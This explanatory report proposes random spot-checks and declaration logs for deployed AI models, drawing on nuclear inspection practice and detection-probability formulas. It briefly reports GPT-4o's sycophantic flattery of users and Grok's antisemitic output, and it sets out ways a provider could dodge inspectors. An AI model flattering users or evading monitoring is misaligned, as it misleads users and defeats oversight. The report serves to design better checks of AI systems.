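# Random spot-checks of deployed AI models in place of retesting every update

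## What a spot-check is and why it might replace full retesting

A spot-check is a test of the AI model a company is currently serving to its users, made at a time the company cannot predict. AI companies test a model for safety before they release it, then continue to change it. In principle, each change could require a *full retest*, which repeats every safety evaluation the model had to pass before release. Full retests are slow and expensive, and updates are frequent. An outside inspector might instead let most updates through unexamined and test at random moments, often enough that an unsafe change would probably be found or that no company would risk making one.

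### What can change behind a model's name

The *served model* is the combination of weights, system prompt, safety filters and routing that answers a user's question. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training. The system prompt is a block of standing instructions that the provider, the company running the service, places before every conversation. Safety filters are separate programs that screen questions and answers and block some of them. Routing sends each question to one of several models. The provider can change any of these components without changing the model's name, and a change it has not declared is a *silent change*.

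*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) adds less obvious items to the list: the numerical precision at which the provider stores the weights, the documents and tools the model can reach, and how much computation it may use on an answer. The paper also describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" in service for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten releases. DeepSeek published notes on those releases, so they were not silent, but a customer relying on a safety test from the first month would have been relying on results for a model no longer offered under that name.

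A safety test measures one configuration, and a change to any component can invalidate the result. Chan recounts in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that an unauthorised change to the system prompt in July 2025 led Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make frequent antisemitic comments. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an article on proposed audit standards, describes the same hazard for auditors, who may take a model with one particular system prompt as representative of what the company deploys.

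Outsiders have no good way to tell when this has happened. Seven of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined publish quantitative safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model now deployed is the one that produced those results.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best documented case of a bad update under an unchanged name is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

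OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several adjustments, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One rewarded the model in training for answers users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users tend to like agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the adjustments together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

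OpenAI did review the update before launch. Its automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality generally looked good. It also ran safety evaluations that could block a launch, but these dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. It gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its expert testers talked with the model, and some of them reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The company weighed the testers' unease against the favourable test results and launched the update.

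The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to soften the effect. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported on 29 April that free users had the old version back and paying users would get it later that day. OpenAI therefore served the update to at least some users for about five days. It had not announced the change in advance because it expected the difference to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had contained too little information.

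This case is awkward both for retesting every update and for spot-checks. OpenAI had tested the update and passed it, and an inspector with the same tests would have passed it too. Even with a better test, a single check placed at random in a month has only about a one in six chance of falling within a given five-day stretch, and users had reported the problem within two days. Before the update went out, an outsider could have written the missing test from OpenAI's Model Spec, the document in which the company sets out how its models should behave. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec already had a whole section against sycophancy.

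The nearest case from 2026 concerns quality rather than safety. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the company's programming tool, all made under unchanged model names:

- From 4 March to 7 April the model spent less effort on reasoning by default. Anthropic explained this change to users inside the product.
- From 26 March to 10 April a bug made the model lose its earlier reasoning at every turn, but only in sessions that had once stood idle for more than an hour.
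- From 16 to 20 April a new line in the system prompt capped the length of answers and made the model's code worse.

The problems did not affect Anthropic's API, through which other companies' software sends requests to the models. Anthropic's tests did not at first reproduce the problems that users described. The prompt line had passed several weeks of internal testing, and engineers found a 3% drop in one evaluation only when they ran a broader set while removing lines one at a time. The idle-session bug is more troubling for an inspector, because a check that opens a fresh session and asks its questions straight away would never have triggered it, no matter how often the check was repeated.

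### Three ways to decide when to test

Retesting every update would leave no gaps if the tester knew about every update, but usually only the provider does. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that any review triggered by an event has this problem, because the outside evaluator depends on accurate and timely reports from the company under review. An honest provider can retest its own updates, and Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. The cost grows with the number of updates, which a later section estimates. Abraham and Bucknall would reduce it by reserving full retests for large changes, such as a new dangerous capability or a marked shift in what the model refuses to do, and asking only for documentation or a log entry for the rest.

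Retesting on a fixed calendar, say every three months, makes the cost predictable and lets evaluators compare one result with the next. But the provider knows the date and can prepare for it. Charnock and colleagues worry about companies that tidy their documents and coach their staff before a visit. With a served model, the provider could simply put the approved version back into service for the day of the test. An unsafe change made just after one test may also stay in place until the next.

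Because the provider does not know when a random check will come, it has to keep the deployed model fit for testing all the time. The cost of testing depends on how many checks the inspector makes rather than how many updates the provider ships. However, outsiders never examine most updates, so the inspector gives up certainty and the whole case for spot-checks rests on probabilities.

### The parts of a spot-check and the three rates that describe it

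In the form of spot-check considered here, the provider keeps a *declaration log*, a record of what it is serving. It submits the log before knowing whether a check will follow and cannot alter it later. It also keeps every declared item, such as a set of weights or a system prompt, available for inspection for an agreed *holding time*. The inspector then picks the time of the check at random. On a *constant-rate schedule*, a check is equally likely at every moment, however recent the last one was, so a provider has no reason to relax after being checked.

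An inspector may begin a spot-check with a *change test*, a statistical test that takes few resources to run and checks whether the served model differs from a reference, such as the declared version. A positive result shows only that something has changed, and the change could be a harmless improvement. To find out whether the served model is unsafe, the inspector has to run safety tests, perhaps a selection from the full retest. The rules for spot-checks must therefore specify whether a violation is an undeclared change, a failed safety test, or either.

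*Test sensitivity* is the chance that one check reveals a violation that is present when the inspector makes the check. *Detection probability* is the chance that the inspector finds a given violation within a given period. People easily confuse these two, and an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows how far apart they can lie. An auditor examines 8 of a company's 20 data-protection controls each year, and recognises a deficient control 80% of the time when looking at it. Test sensitivity is therefore 0.8. The chance of catching one particular deficient control in one audit is

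8/20 × 0.8 = 0.32,

and the detection probability over three annual audits is

1 − (1 − 0.32)³ ≈ 0.686.

The second calculation assumes that the deficiency lasts all three years, but changes to a served model can be much briefer. The GPT-4o update, for example, was live for five days. For such changes, the chance that a check happens while the unsafe version is live replaces the fraction 8/20.

The *false alarm rate* is the chance that a check reports a violation where there is none. At a rate of 1 in 100, an inspector who makes 100 checks a year of compliant providers will wrongly accuse one about once a year. Making a test stricter usually raises both its sensitivity and its false alarm rate, so a designer has to consider the two together.

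### Deterrence and discovery

Spot-checks can serve to detect violations or to deter them, and a regime may do one well and the other badly. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report on arms control for military AI, draws this distinction from older treaty practice. Verification should detect a violation early enough for the other side to respond. If it can't reliably do that, it may still deter cheating, because potential violators can't be sure they won't be caught.

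Deterrence applies to a provider that would knowingly skip a safety test, perhaps to release an update before a competitor. It works before any check takes place, but only if the provider knows about the checks and has something to lose. If the penalty is heavy enough, even a modest chance of detection may deter the provider.

Discovery means finding a change that nobody knew was unsafe. The threat of inspection does little here, because the provider believes the change is safe. The inspector has to find the fault with a test that is sensitive to it, and soon enough to spare users some of the harm. This is much harder than deterrence. A 30% chance of detection per year might deter a company with a lot to lose, but it would leave an innocent mistake in service for the whole year more often than not.

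In the GPT-4o and Claude Code cases, the main problem was that the provider failed to notice a fault, though deterrence might also have helped with GPT-4o. If OpenAI had expected outsiders to test for sycophancy, it might have given more weight to the testers who felt that something was off. Grok's case lies between discovery and deterrence, because the prospect of checks would give a company reason to guard its system prompt against unauthorised edits. These cases don't show that providers rarely skip tests on purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic published their own errors after users had complained, but a provider that knowingly skipped a test would have no such reason to disclose it, and outsiders cannot currently check whether the served model is the one that was tested.

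### Where the idea comes from, and who has proposed it for AI

The theory behind spot-checks comes from arms control. An *inspection game* is a mathematical model of an inspector with limited resources and an inspected party that may gain by breaking a rule. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) traces these models to studies of a nuclear test ban between 1961 and 1968, and then to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which brought in the statistics of measurement error. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) credits Dresher with the classical game played over many periods and Maschler with *inspector commitment*, in which the inspector, before the other side chooses, publicly commits to how often it will inspect. Randomised inspections of nuclear plants began in the 1980s.

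Nobody appears to have tried random spot-checks on a served AI model or published a detailed proposal for them. The closest work is by Charnock and colleagues, who discuss unannounced, randomised checks and note that inspectors of nuclear sites, drug factories and food businesses already use them. But their subject is how AI companies monitor and restrain the AI agents that their own staff use. They regard surprise visits as a supplement for cases where evaluators cannot be present continuously, and they list the burdens of vetting visitors, supervising them and perhaps pausing a training run at short notice. Most of these burdens would not arise if an inspector tested a served model through the same interface as any customer.

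Other proposals share one or two features with a spot-check. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes rerunning a representative sample of evaluations after significant changes, while the model stays in service. This makes the test smaller, but someone still has to know about the change. Chan wants developers to report regularly, after release, on how closely their models follow their published specifications. He also suggests that hardware could one day issue signed proof that the system prompt in use matches the published one. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) audited four chatbots as the public gets them, rather than only the underlying models, which shows that outsiders can test served models.

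*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the mechanism most similar to a spot-check. The system would record the traffic inside a data centre, secure the records so that nobody can change them, and examine a random sample of them in a sealed facility. This could confirm, among other things, that a company runs only approved models, but it would require new equipment in the data centre. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could probably do so after five years of serious effort.

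## Making the provider declare what it serves before an inspection

Providers often change their models for legitimate reasons, so an inspector who finds that a served model differs from last month's version has to know whether the provider declared the change. The declaration counts only if the provider made it before it knew of the check. Otherwise, the provider could declare whatever the inspector had found.

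Nuclear inspectors faced the same difficulty in the 1980s. A factory that makes reactor fuel takes in uranium and ships out fuel all year, so its stock changes between visits for legitimate reasons. The inspectors responded with a procedure called the mailbox, and the declaration log is adapted from it.

### How the nuclear mailbox works

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. In 1984 two researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory, Gordon and Sanborn, worked out the mailbox procedure for IAEA inspections of an American enrichment plant. It runs as follows:

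1. The operator enters the identity and contents of each item, such as a cylinder of uranium or a finished fuel assembly, in the mailbox. It cannot alter the entry later.
2. The operator keeps the item on site for the agreed holding time. After that it may process the item or ship it.
3. The inspectors choose their dates at random from a set of possible dates, which lie close enough together for every item to be on site on at least one of them. The operator does not know which dates they have chosen.
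4. On arrival they read the mailbox, work out which items should still be there, pick some at random and put seals on them.
5. They measure those items and compare the results with the entries.

Fishbone, Moussalli and colleagues (1994), in *Field Test of Short-Notice Random Inspections for Inventory-Change Verification*, give three conditions for such inspections. Every item must be available for selection. The operator must declare each item's contents before knowing which items the inspectors will verify. The operator must also not alter an item after learning that it was selected and before it is measured. If all three conditions hold, the inspectors can extend their result from the sample to everything that passed through the plant, including items that came and went while they were away. If any condition fails, a clean result covers only the items they measured.

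### What happened when inspectors tried it

Surprise visits were in use before the mailbox system, and grew out of the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, in which the states with centrifuge technology negotiated with the IAEA and Euratom, the European inspectorate, from 1980 to 1983. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactors can also make the highly enriched uranium used in weapons. Boyer, Gordon and Jo recount in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (2006) that the operators agreed to let inspectors into the centrifuge halls within two hours of a request, on random dates if the inspectors wished. For plants up to a certain size, the parties expected 4 to 12 visits a year. Inspectors could make these visits without a log of individual items, because highly enriched uranium was not allowed in the halls at all. They could also check an AI model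 without a log if they were looking for behaviour that is forbidden in every version served.

The IAEA then tried random inspections on ordinary material flows, where a log is essential. Sanborn and Lu's *A Review of Existing Model of No-Notice Randomized Inspection* describes the trial at a General Electric fuel plant in the United States in 1989 and 1990. The inspectors came at two hours' notice and aimed to verify everything that entered or left the plant. They failed, and the trial's own report attributed this to conditions that the IAEA had not put in place. One of these, according to Sanborn and Lu, was a working mailbox.

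The Westinghouse fuel plant in South Carolina used a mailbox in its 1993 trial. Staff made about 2,700 entries over six months, adding to them every day, and covered some 1,000 fuel assemblies. Each entry recorded a "birth" (the plant had finished an assembly or received a cylinder), a "change" to the accounts, a "death" (staff had packed the assembly or connected the cylinder to the process) or a shipment. Inspectors arrived unannounced eight times between March and August. On average, the mailbox listed about 160 assemblies in stock. About 24 were still within their holding time, and the inspectors measured a handful of those.

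The mailbox worked well, but Westinghouse sometimes packed assemblies before the required holding time was over, to meet the plant's needs. The holding time was seven days, later reduced to four. About 20% of the assemblies stayed four days or fewer, and 1.5% stayed a single day. Most declarations reached the mailbox the day after production, so an assembly held for only one day could be gone almost as soon as the inspectors had a record of it. Sanborn and Lu write that "a small percentage" of items had no chance of being verified.

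In a trial at the ABB Atom fuel plant in Sweden in 1995 and 1996, the operator declared its work a week in advance and gave inspectors access to the process within 30 minutes. Inspectors could verify nearly all the material in the plant, whether or not it was moving, so short holding times caused no trouble. However, they sorted material by customer order, so the operator could have substituted material from one order for another, and they lacked the resources to find defects with adequate probability. The trial's report was still very optimistic, and the operator liked the approach.

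Japan later adopted random inspections for regular use. Kumakura's *Modification of Short Notice Random Inspection approach for LEU fuel handling facility* describes random inspections with a mailbox as current practice at the country's low-enriched uranium fuel plants.

The trials tested procedures with cooperative operators, and Westinghouse employees co-wrote the report on their company's trial. The trials are good evidence that a busy plant can keep such a log, but they don't measure how often inspectors would catch an operator that was trying to cheat.

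### What a log entry would contain

The most detailed example of a mailbox comes from the Portsmouth uranium plant in the United States, which diluted highly enriched uranium under IAEA observation in 1997 and 1998. Aronson and Gordon (2000) list every field in the mailbox in *The "Mailbox" Computer System for the IAEA Verification Experiment on HEU Downblending*. Most of the fields have a plausible counterpart for a served model, shown in the table below. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and any change to the file gives a different string.

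| Portsmouth entry | Counterpart for a served model |
|---|---|
| Cylinder number | Version identifier, with hashes of the weights, system prompt, safety filters and routing rules |
| Feed station | Products, interfaces and countries in which the version is in service, and its share of requests |
| Event: connection, disconnection or error correction | Event: start of service, change of share, withdrawal or error correction |
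| Date and time of the event | The same |
| Weights, purity and enrichment | Numerical precision, reasoning settings, and the tools and documents the model can reach |
| Minimum holding time | Date until which the provider will keep a copy that can run |
| Note | Reason for the change, and the safety test that covers it |
| Date and time added by the mailbox | Time of receipt, added by whoever holds the log |

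At Portsmouth the operator corrected a mistake by adding a new entry that identified the faulty one by its date and time. A provider should correct its log in the same way, and a correction that arrives after a check has begun should not count in its favour.

To rerun a declared version and get exactly the same answer, inspectors need more detail. MIRI lists the type of hardware, the exact weights at the precision in use, the way the provider divides the model among processors, the software versions, and the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the provider would have to record it continuously. The other details could go in the log entry.

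Even a complete entry describes what the provider changed, not what effect the change had. For the idle-session bug in Claude Code, an accurate log would have shown a new software version and nothing alarming. The entry would have given an inspector a version to test and a date to start from, but the inspector would still have needed the right test to find the fault.

### When the provider must make an entry

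Daily entries suited Westinghouse, where assemblies usually stayed for days. At Portsmouth, staff handled cylinders around the clock, so the IAEA asked them to record each connection or disconnection as soon as they could. That way, the mailbox would be up to date whenever inspectors arrived.

Even a short delay in declaring a new version of a served model is dangerous. If entries were due each evening, a provider could serve an undeclared version all day and declare it only if an inspector had visited. Otherwise it could restore the old version and leave the log blank. The entry should therefore reach the log before the new version answers its first user. ABB Atom's weekly declarations show that an operator that plans ahead can make its declarations in advance, and the software that deploys a new version could write the entry automatically.

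The provider must log each change before making it but doesn't need to wait for approval, so this rule need not slow down urgent repairs. OpenAI would have had to log its emergency change to GPT-4o's system prompt, which takes seconds, and could then have made the change immediately. Gradual rollouts need an entry at each stage because two versions serve different users under the same name for a day or more.

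### How long old versions must stay available

A nuclear operator dislikes long holding times because stock sits idle, and inspectors dislike short ones because they have to visit more often. Boyer and colleagues calculated the exchange rate for an enrichment plant where the IAEA wanted a 50% chance of detecting a diversion within a year:

| Random inspections per year | Holding time for each cylinder |
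|---|---|
| 6 | 32 days |
| 10 | 20 days |
| 14 | 14 days |
| 18 | 11 days |

They judged that 10 to 14 inspections would be bearable for both sides. At Portsmouth, holding times ran from 18 to 186 hours, depending on the size of the cylinder and how much it held. The operator could remove a cylinder early for a good reason, such as a blocked valve, if it explained the reason in the note.

For a served model, holding has to mean keeping a copy that inspectors can run after the version has left service, which a provider can reasonably promise. Nobody should make a provider keep a faulty version in service for an inspector's convenience, and the sooner OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o, the better. Keeping a copy takes storage and some engineering effort to keep old software working, but it does not hold up the business, so holding times could be months instead of days. No holding time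 guarantees a check if checks come at random at a constant average rate, because the gap between them has no upper limit. But with an average of one check a month, a three-month holding time would leave only about a 5% chance of no check in that period.

With an archive, inspectors could also test versions that were in service too briefly for a live check to catch. They could have tested the five-day GPT-4o update weeks after OpenAI withdrew it. The result would have come too late to protect users from the update's flattery, but a provider that expects such tests has a reason to be careful with every version, however short-lived.

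An archived copy of a model cannot recreate the web pages or outside services that the model consulted at the time. The archive also contains only what the provider declared, so inspectors can find undeclared changes only by examining the live service or records of what it did.

### Who holds the log

The provider cannot hold the only copy of a record that it may later want to edit. At Westinghouse, the mailbox was an ordinary desktop computer sealed in an aluminium case along with its keyboard. Staff could insert a diskette but could not type. They also faxed the same data to the IAEA in Vienna, so a second copy existed outside the plant.

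A provider could do the equivalent by sending each entry to the inspector as it is made. But system prompts and routing rules may be trade secrets, and an inspector that held them all would be a tempting target for thieves. The provider could instead send a hash of the full entry, keep the entry itself and reveal it when a check requires it. If the provider has changed a word in the meantime, the hash will not match. A short public part could give the model's name, the date and the kind of change, which would also help customers who rely on an earlier test.

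A hash proves what the provider claimed and when, but not that the claim is true. At Portsmouth, the IAEA checked the mailbox declarations using electronic scales that weighed the cylinders every ten seconds and two cameras that monitored the feed stations. For a served model, the simplest independent check is for the inspector to collect answers from the live service and compare them with answers from the declared version.

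### MIRI's design for sampling past records

The scheme in MIRI's 2026 working draft goes further and records what the servers did, regardless of what the provider says about them. It assumes a treaty between rival states, but as with the mailbox, the provider commits itself first and the verifier samples afterwards.

Devices on the network cables compute hashes of all the traffic that enters or leaves a group of AI servers, and send only the hashes to the verifier. The provider stores the traffic, or the means to reproduce it exactly, and writes a manifest stating what each stretch of hashes represents, such as the answer to a particular request. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the provider must bring the matching data into a sealed facility on its own premises. Separate computers there, each trusted by a different party, check the data against the hashes, rerun the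 computation with the declared model, and check whether that model was on the approved list. Only a brief verdict leaves the facility.

If the data are missing or do not match their hash, the provider fails the check outright. If the rerun produces a different answer, the declaration may be false or the equipment may be faulty, so the parties investigate. They also investigate if the computers' results differ from one another.

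Unlike an archive of versions, this design lets the verifier examine an answer that a real user received weeks ago and establish which model produced it. The verifier can also recheck old records with better tests, so a provider that cheats today could be caught by methods that don't exist yet. But the design needs continuous physical security around the servers, and several of its parts still need engineering tests. A regime could begin with hashed log entries and live queries, which need no access to the data centre, and start recording traffic later.

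### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Two hours' notice of an inspection does little harm if an operator needs much longer to rearrange its centrifuges. At Westinghouse, the inspectors took about three hours after arrival to identify the assemblies they wanted. A provider could rewrite a system prompt many times in three hours. Replacing the weights for every user takes longer (OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o), but a provider that recognised the inspector would only have to send the inspector's requests to the approved version. An inspector can't seal a running model from outside, and therefore has to collect its evidence before announcing itself. Enrichment plants have a milder form of this problem. Boyer and colleagues proposed cameras that would start when the IAEA announced an inspection, to catch anyone removing undeclared cylinders before the inspectors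 got in.

Uranium is also easier to account for than an AI model, because a cylinder can be in only one place. If inspectors find it on the storage pad with its contents intact, nobody has diverted it, and if material is missing, the records will show a discrepancy. A provider, however, can keep a perfect copy of the approved model in its archive and serve users something else. The closest nuclear parallel is uranium that was never recorded. The Hexapartite agreement did not address undeclared uranium, and Boyer and colleagues were still looking for a remedy in 2006. MIRI's draft tries to create similar records for computation, in which the declared work must account for nearly all the traffic leaving the servers and for the capacity they have used.

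Finally, one model name may cover several variants, as it did while OpenAI was restoring the old GPT-4o to free users before paying ones. An inspector who gets one odd answer cannot tell whether it came from an undeclared change or from a declared variant that serves one user in fifty. The log must therefore list every variant in service and the rule that assigns users to it. A provider might declare dozens of variants so that almost anything an inspector found would match one of them. This would be harder if the log also gave each variant's exact share of users and its start and end times, because the inspector could count how often each variant turned up. The provider could also attach the variant's identifier to every answer, which would commit it to a specific claim each time the inspector asked a question.

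## Calculating how many checks are needed

Before calculating how many checks are needed, a designer has to decide what the checks must catch, how soon, and how often they may fail. Nuclear inspectors make these decisions before they plan any visits. For served models, the calculation gives encouraging results when an unsafe change stays in service for a month and poor results when it lasts a few days.

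### Setting the goal

The IAEA aims for a 50% chance of detecting, within one year, the diversion of low-enriched uranium (the usual fuel for power reactors) containing 75 kg of uranium-235.

The quantity reflects the harm that the IAEA wants to prevent. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which needs more enrichment first. The time limit reflects how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts, which the IAEA estimates at 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. The IAEA chooses the probability, commonly 20%, 50% or 90%. It also sets the false alarm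 rate in advance, generally at about 1%.

According to Cochran (2005), *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed these numbers in 1977 as provisional planning guidelines, and the IAEA accepted them on those terms. Cochran thinks the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too large. The IAEA also allows itself a month to detect the loss of plutonium metal, although it expects a state to need only 7 to 10 days to make bomb parts from it. Even detection within those days would leave no time for diplomacy, so Cochran concludes that states without nuclear weapons should not hold a significant quantity of the metal at all. NPEC (2025), an American non-proliferation group that commissioned estimates from him, repeats in slides that timely detection of such a diversion is impossible. An inspectorate can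 therefore meet its own detection goal every year and still detect a violation too late to prevent the harm.

Served models have no agreed goals of this kind, so a designer would have to invent them. One candidate for the quantity is exposure, measured in user-days (one person using the unsafe version for one day). Suppose a regulator wants to catch any unsafe change before it causes 100 million user-days of exposure. That limit also determines how quickly the change must be caught. On a service with 20 million users a day, the regulator would have 5 days if the change reaches everyone and 50 days if it reaches one user in ten.

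Exposure is a poor measure when a single answer can cause serious harm. If a provider removes the filter that blocks instructions for making a weapon, a malicious user may need only one reply. Cochran's objection applies here because no practical number of checks would detect the removal in time. The checks could still deter a provider from removing the filter on purpose, but a designer should not count on them to prevent the first misuse.

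### Checks at random moments

Suppose a violation is present on T days out of a period of T₀ days, and the inspector picks the day of each check at random from the whole period. One check has a chance of T/T₀ of falling on a bad day and a chance of 1 − T/T₀ of missing. If the inspector picks each of r dates without regard to the others, the chance that they all miss is the product of the separate chances. The probability of catching the violation at least once is therefore

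P = 1 − (1 − T/T₀)ʳ.

Boyer and colleagues use this formula for an operator who secretly enriches undeclared uranium. They imagine a plant with a fifth more capacity than its operator admits. The hidden capacity yields 4.08 kg of uranium-235 a day, so the operator needs 18.4 days to make 75 kg, which they round up to 19. They assume that the operator will not risk this during the annual stocktaking, when inspectors are certain to be present for 14 days. That leaves 351 days in the year, and 13 random inspections give

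1 − (1 − 19/351)¹³ ≈ 0.51.

Twelve inspections would give just under a 49% chance of detection, so 13 is the smallest number that meets the IAEA's goal. An operator who used only a tenth of the plant's capacity would need about 37 days, so seven inspections would be enough.

At the time, IAEA inspectors were already visiting such plants as many as 17 to 21 times a year. According to Boyer and colleagues, those visits could not detect this kind of cheating because the inspectors were not checking for undeclared cylinders. The number of checks in the formula includes only those that could reveal the violation.

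For a served model that an inspector checks 12 times a year, T₀ is 365 and r is 12. Assume for now that a check always reveals a violation if one is present. The inspector then has a 64% chance of catching an unsafe change that stays in service for 30 days:

1 − (1 − 30/365)¹² ≈ 0.64.

For a change that lasts three days, the chance is only 9%, and raising it to 50% would take 84 checks a year. The table below gives the number of checks per year for each of the IAEA's three common levels of probability.

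| Time in service | 20% chance of detection | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 82 | 253 | 840 |
| 3 days | 28 | 84 | 279 |
| 5 days | 17 | 51 | 167 |
| 30 days | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 90 days | 1 | 3 | 9 |

Among short violations, one that lasts a tenth as long needs about ten times as many checks for the same chance of catching it. For the five-day GPT-4o update, an inspector with a suitable test would have needed an average of one random check a week to have an even chance of catching it.

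The bad days need not be consecutive. Five separate faults lasting six days each also add up to 30 bad days, so 12 checks have the same 64% chance of catching at least one fault, but an 18% chance of catching any particular one.

By the same formula, if an unsafe version were in service for 22% of the year, or about 81 days, 12 random checks would all miss it about 5% of the time. Twelve clean results therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only violations that lasted more than about 81 days in total.

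On a constant-rate schedule, the number of checks is random and r is its average. The formula becomes P = 1 − e^(−rT/T₀), which gives 63% instead of 64% for the 30-day change. The probability is slightly lower because some years have few checks by chance.

More checks also produce more false alarms. If each check has the IAEA's 1% false alarm rate, a compliant provider that faces 12 checks a year has an 11% chance of at least one false accusation. With 84 checks the chance is 57%, which is higher than the chance of catching the three-day change the checks were meant to find. To bring the yearly figure down to 1%, the inspector would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 8,400 per check, which in practice means repeating the test before accusing anyone.

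### When a check can miss

Boyer and colleagues assume that inspectors who measure a falsified cylinder will always notice. Safety tests of AI models are less reliable, and the formula needs a term for test sensitivity, s. A check can now succeed only if it falls on a bad day and the test works. The chance of both is sT/T₀, so

P = 1 − (1 − sT/T₀)ʳ.

With a sensitivity of 0.8, the chance of catching the 30-day change in 12 checks falls from 64% to 56%. No source reports a measured sensitivity for spot-checks of served models, so 0.8 is only illustrative.

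For short violations, the chance of detection depends almost entirely on the product of r and s. Twenty-four checks with a sensitivity of 0.4 have a 55% chance of catching the 30-day change, almost the same as 12 checks with a sensitivity of 0.8. An inspector can therefore make up for less thorough checks by running more of them, and the better choice depends on the cost per check.

This trade works only if a second check can find what the first one missed. A test that always opened new sessions, for example, would never have found the idle-session bug in Claude Code. Suppose that a test can detect 80% of the possible faults but never the other 20%. The detection probability then cannot exceed 80%, however many checks the inspector makes. For the 30-day change and 12 checks, it is 0.8 × 64%, or 51%. With 84 checks it is just under 80%, whereas the formula for independent misses would give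 more than 99%. The obvious remedy is to vary the tests from one check to the next.

The same term can represent the choice of one version among several. For declared cylinders, Boyer and colleagues multiply the chance that a falsified cylinder is still on site by the chance that inspectors select it. They set the chance of selection between 60% and 80% for most of their calculations. If a provider serves five variants under one name and the inspector tests one at random in each check, the chance of choosing the bad one is a fifth. The 30-day change then counts as if it had lasted six days, and the detection probability with 12 checks falls from 64% to 18%. Testing all five variants in each check would restore the 64%, but each check would take more work.

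### Sampling updates instead of moments

An inspector could instead test a sample of the updates on the provider's list. The IAEA has a standard formula for this kind of sampling, which it uses to decide how many items in a store to measure.

Suppose there are N items, of which d are bad, and the inspector picks n of them at random. Any one bad item escapes selection with a chance of 1 − n/N. The chance that all d escape is roughly (1 − n/N) multiplied by itself d times. If the inspector is willing to accept a chance b of missing them all, then

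(1 − n/N)ᵈ = b,

and solving for n gives

n = N(1 − b^(1/d)),

which the inspector rounds up to a whole number.

Suppose a provider makes 50 updates in a year and an inspector wants a 90% chance of finding at least one bad update, so b is 0.1. If three updates are bad, the inspector must test 27. If only one is bad, the number rises to 45, only five fewer than testing them all.

The IAEA formula can give slightly more checks than are needed. It overestimates the chance of missing every bad item, because once one is left out of the sample, the others are slightly more likely to be in it. Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that, for all cases relevant to safeguards, the exact calculation requires the same number of samples or up to three fewer. With ten bad updates among the 50, for example, the formula gives 11 checks and the exact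 calculation gives 10.

Nuclear inspectors gain more from this formula than AI inspectors would, because a thief who wants a significant quantity must usually take material from many items. The IAEA calculates d by dividing the goal quantity by the average content of an item. A spent fuel assembly may hold about 2 kg of plutonium, so a thief needs at least four to get 8 kg. In a served model, one bad update may do all the harm. If d is 1, inspectors must test 90% of the updates for a 90% chance of detection.

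Checking the live service at random moments can take fewer tests than checking individual updates when faults persist. A harmful line in a system prompt usually survives later updates until someone removes it. An inspector who examines only what each update changed has one chance to find the line, while an inspector who tests the live service has a chance at every check until the line is removed. For a fault that lasts 30 days, 27 live checks give a 90% chance of detection, whereas reaching the same chance by testing individual updates takes 45 tests. Live checks also test the combined effect of all the provider's changes, which matters for faults like GPT-4o's sycophancy.

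Much of this advantage comes from testing the whole model, which an inspector can also do when working from a list of updates. If the 50 updates are evenly spaced, a 30-day fault is present in about four successive versions. An inspector who picks versions from the list and tests each one as a complete system needs only 22 tests for a 90% chance of finding at least one of those four. This works only for declared changes, because undeclared ones will not be on the list.

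For brief declared changes, sampling from the list is better, because the inspector can test archived copies. If one of the 50 updates is bad, an inspector who tests 12 of them has a 24% chance of including it, even if it was live for only an hour. Twelve live checks have a 9% chance of catching a three-day change. With 12 tests, the two methods are equally likely to catch a fault confined to one update if it lasts about eight days. A regime could divide its tests between the live service, for persistent and undeclared faults, and the archive, for short-lived declared versions.

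Archives and records also change the meaning of T. *Random Inspection Planning For Misuse Detection In Safeguards* (Krieger, Bevill and colleagues, 2021) defines T as the time for which signs of misuse remain at a nuclear facility, which may be longer than the misuse itself. If an AI provider keeps each declared version for 90 days after withdrawing it, and every check covers the whole archive, a change that lasted three days can be inspected for 93 days. Twelve checks a year would then have a 97% chance of finding it. At 50 updates a year, however, each check would involve testing about a dozen old versions.

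### What has to be true for the formulas to work

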